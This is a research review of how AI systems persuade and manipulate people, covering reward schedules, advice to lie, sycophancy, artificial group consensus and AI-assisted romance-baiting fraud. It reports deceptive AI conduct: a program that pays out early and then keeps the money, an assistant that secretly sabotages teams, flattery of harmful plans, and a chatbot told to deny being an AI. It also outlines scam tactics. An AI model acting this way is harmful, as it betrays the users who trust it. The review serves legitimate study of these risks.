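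When Dezfouli and colleagues trained the program to earn as much as possible, it learned a strategy much like this. It made high repayments early on, including up to 75 percent to people who had sent very little, then cut them sharply and returned nothing in the last round. Playing against 209 people, it earned significantly more than in a comparison condition with random play. Another version, trained to make both players' earnings as equal as possible, narrowed the gap between them. It also began with generous repayments, so people can't tell from early generosity alone what a system was trained to do.

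Repayments affect how much people invest because people learn from them. *Trust learning in the repeated trust game* reviews studies that used this kind of game. Most found that people adjust their investments to how trustworthy their partner turns out to be, although first impressions can still matter.

A delivered reward differs from a promise mainly in giving the recipient evidence about whether more money will come, so they don't have to rely on a guess. Even after four payments, that evidence can mislead them, because a partner who gains by making those payments may gain more by keeping the fifth sum, which is larger.

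Delivering a reward also costs the manipulator money. Suppose a system pays people £5 for each of four small favours, then asks for a £100 deposit, which it will keep. It has spent £20 on each person, so it makes a profit only if more than one in five pay the deposit. Those who refuse are £20 better off. A promise alone costs almost nothing, so it can make a profit even if nearly everyone ignores it.

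A manipulator can reduce this cost by paying people out of their own money. In the trust game, the program kept 3 of the 12 units even when it returned 75 percent, and small early payouts in investment scams can work similarly. A company can also reward its users with points, which cost it almost nothing to issue.

People may trust a chatbot even if it has not first benefited them. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed five reasoning questions in a row with a language model. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. When people saw the correct answer after each conversation, the model that was always right persuaded them 67 percent of the time and the one that was always wrong 21 percent. Without that feedback, the figures were 38 percent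 and 48 percent.

People tended to rely heavily on the model from the start and to rely on it less only after seeing it make mistakes, so a good record mostly preserved existing trust. The participants were judging answers and received no money from the model, but the result suggests one advantage of payments over advice. People can easily check whether money has arrived, but they may never find out whether advice was correct.

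### What has followed

*Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* describes a contest to design reward schedules that would bias people's choices as strongly as possible. Some teams used mathematical models of choice, and others used psychological principles. According to Hebrew University's *Beyond intuition*, well-calibrated models made it possible to shape behaviour with surprising accuracy.

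In *Learning to Lie* (2025), an AI assistant worked with teams of people for ten rounds without trying to harm them, then spent 15 rounds trying to lower their scores. For 13 teams, it planned its attack using a model of human behaviour learned from data, and these teams scored clearly below what their first ten rounds predicted. For the other 12, it used a model based on psychological theory, and the drop could have been due to chance. Predictions from earlier rounds are a weak substitute for a control group, since teams may get tired, but tiredness wouldn't explain why the attack based on data did significantly more damage than the one based on theory. The assistant attacked by influencing the teams' decisions, though, not by offering payment.

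Language models have mainly improved the first half of Dezfouli's method, predicting what people will do. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes Centaur, a version of Meta's Llama model that Marcel Binz and colleagues trained further on data from psychology experiments. Centaur predicted the choices of people who were not in its training data better than specialised models did, and it also worked on unfamiliar tasks. A general model like this might remove the need to train a new imitation player for every game, as Dezfouli's team had to. Another program would still have to learn which rewards to give, and no language model seems to have done this with paid participants in a published experiment.

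### Advice to lie for money

An AI can also use a reward that someone else is offering. Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023), in *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, asked 1,817 people to roll a die in private and report the result. Each point reported was worth 50 pence, up to £3 for a six, although only one participant in ten received the money. The researchers couldn't see the rolls, but they knew honest reports would average 3.5.

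Most participants first read short advice that encouraged them either to be honest or to lie. People wrote some of the texts, and GPT-J, a small open language model that the researchers had trained on such texts, wrote the rest. The table shows the results for participants who knew only that the author was equally likely to be a person or an AI.

| Advice | Average report | Reported a six |
|---|---|---|
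| None | 3.99 | 20.7% |
| AI, for honesty | 4.01 | 21.9% |
| Human, for honesty | 3.93 | 19.3% |
| AI, for lying | 4.60 | 32.4% |
| Human, for lying | 4.59 | 38.9% |

The AI's advice to lie raised the average report by 0.61 points, which was worth about 30 pence to a participant who was paid, or 3 pence on average given the small chance of being paid. Advice to be honest had no detectable effect, although it could have lowered reports, since people who read no advice over-reported by almost half a point on average.

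Knowing that an AI had written the advice made no difference to people's honesty. Those who knew reported 4.62 on average after the advice to lie. The others couldn't tell who had written the advice, and guessed correctly half the time.

The advice may have worked by giving people an excuse. Those who read advice to lie thought inflating a report was more common, and somewhat more appropriate, than did those who read advice to be honest. Other people seem to accept the excuse too. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025) found that people punished selfish behaviour more leniently if either an AI or a human had advised it.

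Everyone in the die experiment could earn the same amount, so the results show the effect of the advice, not the money. Participants stood to gain at the researchers' expense by following the advice, which made them accomplices rather than victims. It is probably easier to talk someone into taking extra money than into giving up their own.

A trusted AI adviser may have little effect on people's choices when it isn't pushing for a particular one. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5 or another participant, neither of whom had instructions to favour a particular split. Participants rated the chatbot as much more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. But they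 gave the charity an average of £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, compared with £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice. These differences could be due to chance, although with about 140 people in each group, the experiment could have missed an effect of a few pounds.

### Letting a machine do the cheating

The temptation of a gain also depends on what people have to do to get it. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues showed participants ten die rolls and paid them a cent for every point they reported. Reporting the rolls honestly would earn 35 cents in total, and reporting ten sixes would earn 60.

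When people reported the rolls themselves, 95 percent were honest. People tend to be more honest when the rolls appear on a computer screen, as they did here, than when they roll a die in private, as Leib's participants did. Others had a simple program report for them. About 75 percent were honest when they had to specify which number it should report for each roll, and about half were when they chose example data to train it on. When they set a dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit", only about 15 percent were honest. The other 85 percent includes people who set the dial just one notch from full accuracy, because the researchers counted any other setting as cheating.

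The same 25 cents was available each time, so people were evidently more willing to take it when they didn't have to spell out the lie. Nothing had urged them to cheat. An AI might therefore get more cooperation by offering someone a vague goal than by offering a larger reward, though the experiment didn't test this.

Paying people often failed to get them to carry out someone else's lie. Köbis and colleagues gave participants written instructions to cheat as much as possible and paid them for following the instructions. The participants obeyed about 25 to 40 percent of the time, depending on the task, while the four language models in the study obeyed about 60 to 95 percent of the time.

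### Paid work for AI agents

AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, can already post paid tasks for people on RentAHuman, a website that launched in February 2026. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected 303 listings from the site that month. Of these, 99 came through software channels rather than the ordinary web page, although a person may have been behind some of them. The median pay was $25 per worker.

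The listings had attracted 50,953 applications, with a median of 29 per listing. But applying takes little effort, and 35 of the 37 listings marked as completed showed no worker hired. Applicants also could not reliably tell whether they would be working for a machine, because the site's data labelled 300 of the 303 posters as human, including all who had used the software channels.

By late May, the labels had changed somewhat. In *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, YeckehZaare (2026) examined 779 listings, nearly all from RentAHuman, and found 72 whose posters were labeled as agents or bots, under only 20 displayed names. Almost half of all 779 listings required some action in the physical world, and 31 percent asked for proof of identity, so workers might have to give up personal information as well as time.

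An open offer of pay usually isn't manipulative, but the applications show that many people will respond to small offers on a site that advertises AI employers. Neither study compared AI employers with human ones or followed workers through to payment, so the applications can't show whether people would do something for an AI's money that they would refuse to do for a person's.

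## Experiments on flattery, self-comparison and group pressure

Praising people costs less than paying them, and chatbots often praise users without being told to. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for an AI agreeing with its user or praising them more than the facts justify. Flattery is one kind of status appeal, so experiments on sycophancy come closer to testing status appeals than the studies of argument and payment do.

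Research on flattering computers goes back to a 1997 experiment by B. J. Fogg and Clifford Nass. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) explains a related idea, Computers Are Social Actors, which holds that people mindlessly apply social rules to machines. If they do, a compliment or a group's disapproval might influence people even when they know the source is software.

### Agreeable and disagreeable chatbots

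Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) had 3,285 people talk to chatbots in three experiments for *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. Hedrih (2026) describes the set-up in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans rated their support for gun control and how certain they were, before and after a short chat with GPT-4o. The researchers told one version of the chatbot to validate the participant's view and another to question it. A third version had no special instructions, and a control group chatted about cats and dogs.

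*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the agreeable chatbot made people's attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised their certainty by 4.04 points. The disagreeable chatbot made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme than in the control group, and the ordinary chatbot had no clear effect on extremity. These shifts are small compared with the 15 points by which Hackenburg's chatbots moved people who disagreed with them, but people who already hold a view have less room to move towards it.

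A second experiment, with 1,019 people and GPT-5, covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. The third, with 1,183 people, used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini to find out which part of sycophancy changes people's minds. Some of the agreeable and disagreeable chatbots gave facts, while others only validated or disputed what the person said. The agreeable chatbots left people with more extreme attitudes than the disagreeable ones did, but only when the chatbots gave facts. Validation mainly affected how much people enjoyed the conversation.

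So the compliments made the chat pleasant, but most of the persuasion came from a one-sided choice of facts. This fits the political experiments, in which chatbots persuaded people most effectively with information. The hardening of opinions is therefore poor evidence that status appeals are powerful, because compliments, the part of sycophancy that appeals to status, contributed little to it. Participants also considered the agreeable chatbots unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased, so they were unlikely to correct for the one-sided facts.

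Rathje and colleagues' other main result was that people who had talked to agreeable chatbots were more inclined to rate themselves as better than average on desirable traits such as intelligence and empathy, though a short chat about gun control gave them very little evidence about either.

A longer study, *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), did not find this effect. It followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks, and those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day. Compared with a neutral chatbot, an agreeable one raised people's ratings of themselves against the average person by 0.06 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Their ratings against particular people in their lives rose by 0.11 standard deviations, which could also be chance.

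The two chatbots may have flattered people differently. Ibrahim's was designed to affirm people's views and reasoning. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) modelled one of their chatbots on Rathje's and told it to make people feel intelligent and correct. Perhaps a chatbot has to compliment people, not just agree with them, to raise their sense of rank. The effect could also wear off within days. So far, the evidence that AI raises people's view of their own rank comes from one team's experiments with short conversations.

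The agreeable chatbot did change how Ibrahim's participants compared it with other people. On a seven-point scale, users of the neutral chatbot felt 0.56 points less understood by it than by the people around them. With the agreeable chatbot, the gap was 0.13 points. Users of the agreeable chatbot were also less satisfied with their social lives, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70, although they spent as much time with others as before. The statistics suggest that satisfaction fell because friends and family compared less well with the chatbot, but the researchers did not vary that comparison directly.

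### Taking the user's side in a quarrel

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 11 models affirm their users' actions. It used 3,027 requests for advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and 6,560 statements describing harmful or dishonest acts. The models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did.

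That figure appears to be a difference in percentage points. On the requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39 percent of the time and the models were 48 points higher, at about 87 percent. On the Reddit posts, the models endorsed the user's action 51 percent of the time. The human rate was zero because the researchers had picked posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models endorsed 47 percent of the harmful statements.

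These rates count only replies that clearly endorsed or clearly rejected the action. The typical model took a clear side on only about 1,430 of the 6,560 harmful statements. An endorsement rate of 47 percent therefore means that it clearly endorsed roughly one in ten of all the harmful statements, which is still a lot for plans such as forging a supervisor's signature.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the first two, participants imagined being in one of four disputes in which Reddit users had sided against them, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, they recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows the difference in ratings, on a seven-point scale, between people who got flattering replies and people who got critical ones.

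| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real dispute, live conversation | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute. In an exploratory analysis, 75 percent of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had received flattery. This may be because the flattering replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often.

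Neither the warmth of the reply nor its label clearly affected these judgements. People trusted a reply less and thought it was worse when they believed an AI had written it, but it swayed them just as much. In the experiment that varied the label, flattery had more effect on people who saw its source as objective.

The experiments did not include a neutral reply, because Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral answers as agreement. So the differences in the table could arise because flattery made people more stubborn, criticism made them more contrite, or both. No forum had ruled on the real disputes, so some participants may have been in the right, and the critical chatbot may have led them to apologise when they had done nothing wrong. The results show that a chatbot's verdict affects how people see a quarrel, and that most of the models tend to side with the user. The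 smaller effect in real disputes is probably the better guide to ordinary life, where people know the history and the other person.

### What companies gain from flattery

Participants in Cheng's study rated the flattering replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality than the critical ones and trusted the flattering models more. They also said they were about 13 percent more likely to return to those models with similar questions.

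Developers train models partly on what users like and track how often they come back. Suppose a company tests two versions of a chatbot and releases the one users rate higher. If that is the more flattering version, the company will release it even if nobody there decided to flatter users. After many such tests, the chatbot may become very sycophantic. A company that removes the flattery risks losing users to a competitor that keeps it. Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces are unlikely to solve the problem and propose that regulators require tests for sycophancy before release.

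Cheng's participants had only a disapproving model for comparison, so their preference for the agreeable one may reflect a dislike of disapproval. Ibrahim and colleagues partly addressed this by letting 500 people try an agreeable, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without labels. Of these participants, 54.6 percent wanted to continue with the agreeable chatbot, and those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to.

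But 45 percent preferred one of the other two, and those who picked the challenging chatbot were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. Some users evidently want candour. People who want to continue after a few minutes also may not pay for a subscription, and customers who lose money on bad advice may leave. Companies do have an incentive to flatter, but these experiments don't show how large it is.

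Flattery could also help a chatbot sell something else. In Ibrahim's three-week study, users of the agreeable chatbot reported stronger intentions to act on its advice than users of the other two. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because an agreeable chatbot often advises people to do what they already had in mind. A better test would have a chatbot flatter people for a while and then recommend the expensive fund.

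### How people become certain without learning anything

A chatbot can make people overconfident even if it never lies and they reason perfectly. Batista and Griffiths show this with a Bayesian model, which describes how an ideal reasoner revises a belief based on evidence.

Suppose a designer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that she is unusually talented, and asks a chatbot to show her ten comments from a large file of client feedback. Talented designers get favourable comments 80 percent of the time, and ordinary ones get them 50 percent of the time. Each favourable comment should therefore multiply her odds of being talented by 1.6 (80 divided by 50), and each unfavourable one should multiply them by 0.4 (20 divided by 50).

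If she is ordinary and the chatbot picks comments at random, she will typically see five favourable and five unfavourable ones. Her odds of being talented fall from 1 to about 0.11, so she puts the chance at 10 percent, which is closer to the truth. A sycophantic chatbot first asks what she believes. If she says she is talented, it selects eight favourable comments and two unfavourable ones, the mix a talented designer would have. The odds rise to 6.9, and she becomes 87 percent sure. Although every comment is genuine and her arithmetic is correct, the comments are no evidence of talent, because the chatbot would have shown her the same mix whether or not she was talented.

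In Batista and Griffiths's general case, a person has a first piece of evidence, *d₀*, and picks a hypothesis, *h\**, in proportion to how probable it seems given that evidence. An honest source would draw the next piece of evidence from the world, while a sycophantic one draws it from *p(d | h\*)*, the evidence one would expect to see if the person were right. The person doesn't know this and updates as if the evidence came from the world. Averaged over everyone who might ask, belief in any hypothesis *h* stays at exactly *p(h | d₀)*, its value before the conversation. In the example, half the designers guess that they are talented and half that they are ordinary. Each group becomes surer of its guess, leaving almost nobody in doubt, while the average belief that they are talented stays at 50 percent.

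The designer's only mistake is assuming that the chatbot picked the comments impartially. If she knew how it chose them, she would ignore them and stay at 50 percent. United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket* describes a similar model in which the user's idea also becomes bolder after each round of approval, so even an ideal reasoner can gradually become certain of something false.

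Batista and Griffiths tested their prediction on 557 people with a version of a well-known puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and tried to guess the rule behind them. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but people tend to guess something narrower, such as numbers that go up by two. Participants then saw two more sequences from GPT-5.1 and rated their confidence from 0 to 100 each time.

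| Sequences from the chatbot | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Chosen to contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Chosen to fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on what to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The ordinary chatbot had much the same effect as one told to confirm people's guesses. Another version, told to praise people enthusiastically, had a success rate of 11.8 percent. This again suggests that the choice of evidence harms people's judgement more than the praise does.

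Before the final confidence rating, 16 percent of the people who saw random sequences dropped out, compared with 2 percent of those who saw confirming ones. That gap is too small to explain a fivefold difference in success. A more serious limitation is that the researchers knew the rule and could prepare unbiased examples of it, whereas a chatbot has no such examples when someone asks about their talent or their marriage. The puzzle also suits the theory unusually well, because the typical first guess is wrong in a way that confirming examples can't reveal. Someone whose first guess is right loses little by having it confirmed.

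### One person against several AIs

People also judge themselves against a group, and a company can produce a group of AIs as easily as a single one. In the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments, people went along with an obviously wrong answer in 37 percent of trials when everyone around them gave it. Psychologists say people may conform because they take the group's agreement as evidence that it is right, or because they want to avoid standing out.

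Early experiments on whether people conform to machines had mixed results. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) cites two robot versions of Asch's experiment, only one of which found significant conformity.

In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (Song, Tan and colleagues, 2024), 94 people discussed two social issues, including self-driving cars, with one, three or five AI agents that all held the same opinion. Only the number of agents varied, not the arguments they made. On a scale from 1 to 6, participants who disagreed with a single agent moved 0.16 points away from its view on average, while those who disagreed with three agents moved 0.51 points towards theirs. Five agents had no more effect than three, and some people reacted by moving further from the agents' view.

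With more agents, participants didn't find the arguments clearly more convincing, but more of them felt pressured. One of 31 people reported pressure from a single agent, compared with four of 33 from three agents and six of 30 from five. One participant said the agents seemed to be "in a high school clique that I wasn't a part of". The study was small, and the difference in opinions was clear on only one of the two issues. *The More, The Stronger?* (2025) also found that five agents changed people's opinions of two paintings more than one agent did.

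In an online experiment by Tsuchiya and Baba, 348 people each made 50 predictions from short profiles of real people. Participants answered, saw advice from one, three or five AIs, and answered again. Each AI was right 70 percent of the time. The table shows how often participants who first disagreed with the majority of a three-AI panel switched to the majority's answer.

| Prediction | All three AIs agreed | Two against one |
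|---|---|---|
| Whether someone earned more than $50,000 | 84% | 44% |
| Whether a defendant would reoffend | 56% | 28% |
| Whether someone wanted a second date | 63% | 35% |

In the income task, people who started with the right answer kept it 21 percent of the time when all three AIs were wrong, compared with 60 percent when one of the three agreed with them. Asking more AIs did not by itself make people clearly more likely to switch, so whether the AIs agree seems to matter more than how many there are. However, the researchers didn't control when the AIs agreed, and the AIs may have agreed more often on cases that participants also found easy when they looked again.

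Few of these participants felt pushed. They mostly treated agreement as evidence, which can be sensible. If three advisers are each right 70 percent of the time and make unrelated mistakes, all three will be right in 34.3 percent of cases and all wrong in 2.7 percent. When they are unanimous, they are therefore right about 93 percent of the time. But if the three advisers are copies of one model, they always agree and are right only 70 percent of the time. People who mistake the copies for independent advisers will trust them too much.

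How a group's opinion develops also affects how persuasive the group is. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives*, had 127 people interact with three AI agents. On questions with a correct answer, a united majority changed opinions fastest and most. A single agent that kept disagreeing had less influence at first but sometimes caused slower, deeper changes. In a third version, the other agents gradually adopted one agent's opinion, and watching it spread was itself persuasive.

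### Artificial crowds online

Social media already contains many automated accounts, and Song and colleagues warn that malicious actors could use groups of agents to manipulate public opinion. Lee and Lee raise the same concern about artificial consensus. Someone who controls a hundred accounts could make one opinion look like the views of a hundred people, either by having all the accounts agree at once or by having some pose as doubters who change their minds one by one.

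The laboratory results could understate the danger, because the participants knew they were dealing with AI, whereas online they might mistake AI accounts for people. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) studied groups of humans and AI agents who communicated in pairs over 40 rounds. People were less willing to adopt an expression from a partner they judged to be an AI, but this reluctance was weaker when agents made up a large share of the group. If that holds more widely, recognising bots would protect people less in groups with many bots.

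The results could also overstate the effect, since people online can scroll past messages that participants had to read. Real crowds contain dissenters, and in Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment a single dissenter greatly weakened the panel's influence. An operator would therefore have to drown out everyone who disagreed as well as add voices.

Group pressure is also only loosely related to status. People who give in to avoid standing out want to belong, which Anderson and colleagues distinguish from wanting to be respected. Others give in because they take the group's agreement as evidence that it is right, and they may have neither motive.

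### The missing test of rivalry

None of these experiments had an AI use rivals, rankings or the fear of falling behind to get people to give up or risk something they valued. Rathje's chatbots raised people's opinion of their own rank but didn't ask for anything in return. Cheng's participants became less willing to apologise, which could damage a friendship, but the chatbot had told them they were right, not that somebody was overtaking them. The groups of AI agents changed participants' opinions and predictions, but participants lost nothing of their own by following them.

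Outside the laboratory, chatbots also comment on users' status. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined the chat logs of people who had suffered delusions and found that 37.5 percent of the chatbots' messages ascribed grand significance to the user and 3.6 percent claimed that others admired the user. Without a comparison group, such logs can't show what the remarks led people to do.

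A direct test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could give freelancers £20 and have a chatbot offer them an £8 AI tool. The chatbot could tell one group, truthfully, that 60 percent of the freelancers who compete for their clients have bought it. That figure also suggests the tool is good, so a second group would hear that 60 percent of freelancers in another country, who work for other clients, have bought it. A third group would hear only what the tool does. If the first group bought more often than the second, rivalry would be the likely reason.

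It is hard to predict how well a chatbot's warning about rivals would work. Fear of missing out kept many of the students in Bursztyn's study on Instagram, which suggests that such a warning could work well. But if Bottan's estimates are right, a remark in a private chat may do little unless the chatbot can also show the result to the person's friends or competitors.

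## Evidence from investment and romance fraud

Most experiments put only pennies at stake, but swindlers use false promises to take people's savings. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which counts complaints about internet crime, people reported losing $8.6 billion to investment fraud in 2025, more than to any other type of crime. They reported losing $7.2 billion to cryptocurrency investment fraud. Criminal groups in Southeast Asia run most of these schemes, using the forced labour of trafficked people.

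Many of these groups practise romance baiting, in which a swindler befriends or courts someone online for weeks and then talks them into a fake investment. Many people call this "pig butchering", but Interpol discourages the term because it demeans the victims. The swindler promises profits, flatters the victim and displays wealth. Researchers can't randomly assign victims to swindlers who do or don't make promises, so the evidence shows how swindlers combine these methods but not how much each one contributes.

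### How the scam unfolds

Researchers have studied both the victims of romance baiting and the operations behind it. Oak and Shafiq (2025), in *Hello, is this Anna?*, interviewed 26 victims. Asyalı, Frank and Hölzmer (2026), in *Fake it till you make it*, analysed 26 training manuals for scam workers from public Telegram channels. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed five victims and 145 people who had worked inside scam operations. The three studies describe much the same sequence.

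Workers first send large numbers of messages, often pretending to have the wrong number, or approach people on dating apps and social media. They rely on people's politeness, curiosity and, in some cases, loneliness. They soon ask about the person's age, job, marital status, home and car, which sounds friendly but also reveals who has money. They drop anyone who is poor, slow to reply or persistently doubtful, and move the others to a private messaging app. The people who reach the later stages are therefore not typical, and the scam would probably work less well on the people the workers dropped.

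Building trust takes weeks or months. The worker writes every day, asks whether the person has eaten or slept well, and confides invented hardships so that the person will confide in return. Later the two may discuss buying a house or having children together. This appeals to the person's wish for love and company. If the person doesn't want a romance, the worker may offer friendship instead, for example by taking an interest in their children. The worker also occasionally mentions having made money from investments, without asking for anything.

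A senior specialist usually takes over to run the fake investment. The victim puts a small sum into what looks like a trading app, sees a profit and can often withdraw real money. The scammer presses for larger deposits only after this, appealing to the victim's desire for profit and fear of missing a rare chance.

Early payouts cost swindlers little. If a victim deposits $500, sees the balance rise to $650 and withdraws it all, the swindlers lose $150. Even if only one victim in 300 then deposits $50,000 and never gets it back, they still make a profit. The program in Dezfouli's trust game learned a similar strategy of repaying generously at first and then keeping the money.

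When the victim tries to withdraw a large balance, the group demands a tax or a fee. This is the hidden cost described earlier, and a victim who has already withdrawn money once has some reason to pay it. Oak and Shafiq found that swindlers also keep coming back to their victims, who become more vulnerable to further scams. The FBI describes one such scam, in which somebody offers to recover the lost money, exploiting the victim's wish to undo the loss.

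Swindlers can delay the promise of profit if it would put someone off. For a long time, one victim in Gressel's study refused to invest because it seemed risky. The swindler praised her caution, apologised for making her uncomfortable and asked her to help manage his account instead. She was willing to do this as a favour to someone she trusted. He then began to talk about making money together and moving to the same city.

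### Displays of wealth and the wish for self-improvement

Scammers signal wealth almost from the start. The manuals that Asyalı and colleagues studied describe an ideal persona who is rich but modest, kind and devoted to family. One manual warns that stating a high salary looks like showing off, and recommends hinting at wealth through stories and photographs of daily life. Some manuals list luxury brands or include notes on wine, classical music and golf.

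A swindler's display of wealth may work as a status appeal if the victim envies the swindler's position and wants to reach it. The victim may also take the wealth as evidence that the investments pay, even without caring about rank. The manuals don't show which matters more.

Workers also learn to raise victims' ambitions. One manual suggests that if a victim dreams of buying a Honda, the worker should talk them into wanting a Mercedes or a Porsche. The victim then needs a bigger profit, which requires a bigger deposit.

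Asyalı and colleagues pay particular attention to how swindlers exploit the wish for self-improvement. Swindlers present investing as a skill the victim can learn, with themselves as mentors. They arrange small gains, and sometimes small losses, so that the victim seems to be getting better at it. They praise the victim's foresight and say the victim is progressing faster than they did. If the victim hesitates, they treat it as weakness or outdated thinking. They also stress that the decision belongs to the victim, who may then feel that each deposit was their own idea.

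In older romance scams, the swindler typically asks for money for an invented emergency, and the victim pays to help someone else. In romance baiting, victims believe they are building their own future and becoming more capable. This may make the fraud harder to recognise, because victims who admit that the profits are false must also admit that they never gained the skill they thought they had.

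The manuals also contain open appeals to the fear of missing out. One tells workers to describe inside information as rare and valuable, and to mention a friend who earned much less than she could have because she deposited too little. This is the closest the fraud evidence comes to the missing test of rivalry, but the friend's story is a warning about lost profit as much as about falling behind.

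These documents show what criminal groups teach, but not whether it works. A group that depends on victims' deposits has a reason to drop methods that fail, but it might still repeat useless advice for years. The manuals are undated and mostly concern Chinese victims, and the researchers relied partly on translation software to read them. The psychological labels are also loose. Asyalı and colleagues considered 38 theories and kept seven, including Maslow's hierarchy of needs. That theory covers safety, love, esteem and personal growth, so it would fit almost any friendly conversation. But one manual cites Maslow by name, so at least some of the psychology is deliberate.

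### How scam groups use AI

Running this scam takes a lot of routine conversation. Gressel and colleagues mapped one division of about 300 people in Myanmar and found that 87 percent of them worked on contacting victims and gaining their trust. The other 13 percent handled the final fraud, management, money laundering and technology. These shares may differ elsewhere. Most people in the larger group follow scripts and send text messages, which language models can do well.

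The researchers began asking about AI in late 2024. All 34 insiders they interviewed from then on said they used ChatGPT every day. They used it to translate messages, make their writing sound fluent or upper-class, and draft replies based on earlier chats. Workers also commonly used face-swapping software for short video calls. Nobody described an AI that ran the whole trust stage by itself.

The insiders said the main reason was cost, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than an AI service. In *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans* (Greenberg, 2026), the researcher Yisroel Mirsky adds that groups also collect ransoms for the people they hold. The earlier comparison of human and chatbot costs therefore doesn't apply to a group that pays its workers almost nothing. But AI services have been getting cheaper, and police raids make compounds riskier to run.

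OpenAI's investigations of its own users support this account. *Romance-baiting scam* (2025) describes a network, apparently in Cambodia, that mostly used ChatGPT to translate chats between Chinese and Japanese or English. Its operators ran accounts with profile pictures of young women and replied to strangers' social media posts, often about golf. They typically targeted men who appeared to be over 40, many of them in medical professions. The operators later boasted of large investment profits and offered to guide the target through investing. Many attempts failed, and some targets called the conversation a scam. Other chats mentioned transfers of thousands of dollars, but OpenAI couldn't see whether anyone had paid.

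OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the criminals the company banned were adding AI to their existing ways of working, not designing new ones around it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes one exception, a fake dating agency aimed at young men in Indonesia that combined messages from human operators using ChatGPT with an automated chatbot. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) covers another group in Cambodia, which ran investment, romance and gambling scams and also posed as the police. This group used ChatGPT for invented identities, translation, promotional material and internal work, according to Bîzgă's *OpenAI shuts down ChatGPT accounts used by organized scam networks* (2026).

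OpenAI sees only what people do with its own products, so its reports don't cover groups that run open models on their own computers. The company also has an interest in how the public sees its products. OpenAI says that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as to run them, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*. That ratio doesn't measure how much money is stolen or saved, and one scammer could use ChatGPT to steal more than it helps a thousand cautious users save.

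### A week of messages from an AI

Gressel's team then tested whether an AI could build trust without human help. They recruited people from a university community and related networks for a study of how people form relationships online. For seven days, each participant spent at least 15 minutes a day messaging each of two partners on WhatsApp. The participants thought both partners were people, but one was an AI. Of the 32 people who enrolled, 22 completed the study. The researchers say the others withdrew for reasons unrelated to the study.

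The AI ran mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in early 2025. The researchers' software made its messages look more like a person's texting, since instant, long, perfect replies would have revealed that it was a chatbot. The AI also sometimes wrote first after a long silence, and it had instructions to deny being an AI. The human partners were university recruits with six hours of training. The AI and the human partners both followed a week-long plan based on real scams but kept the relationship platonic.

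On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. Of the 22 participants, about ten (46 percent) installed the AI's app and about four (18 percent) installed the human's.

The sample is too small for a precise estimate. Among similar people, the AI's true success rate could plausibly be between 27 and 65 percent, and the human partners' rate between 7 and 39 percent. Everyone received both requests, so the strength of the comparison also depends on how many people installed both apps. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about 3 percent of the time if all four people who agreed to the human's request also agreed to the AI's, and about 18 percent of the time if none of them did. The result suggests, but doesn't establish, that the AI was more persuasive.

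The gap may also partly reflect the different apps. The human recommended a puzzle game, while the AI recommended a productivity app. Greenberg reports that the AI claimed to have written the app itself. Many people would try a friend's own app as a favour but see no reason to download a game. The researchers used different apps so that participants wouldn't become suspicious, but they could have swapped the apps for half of the participants to control for this.

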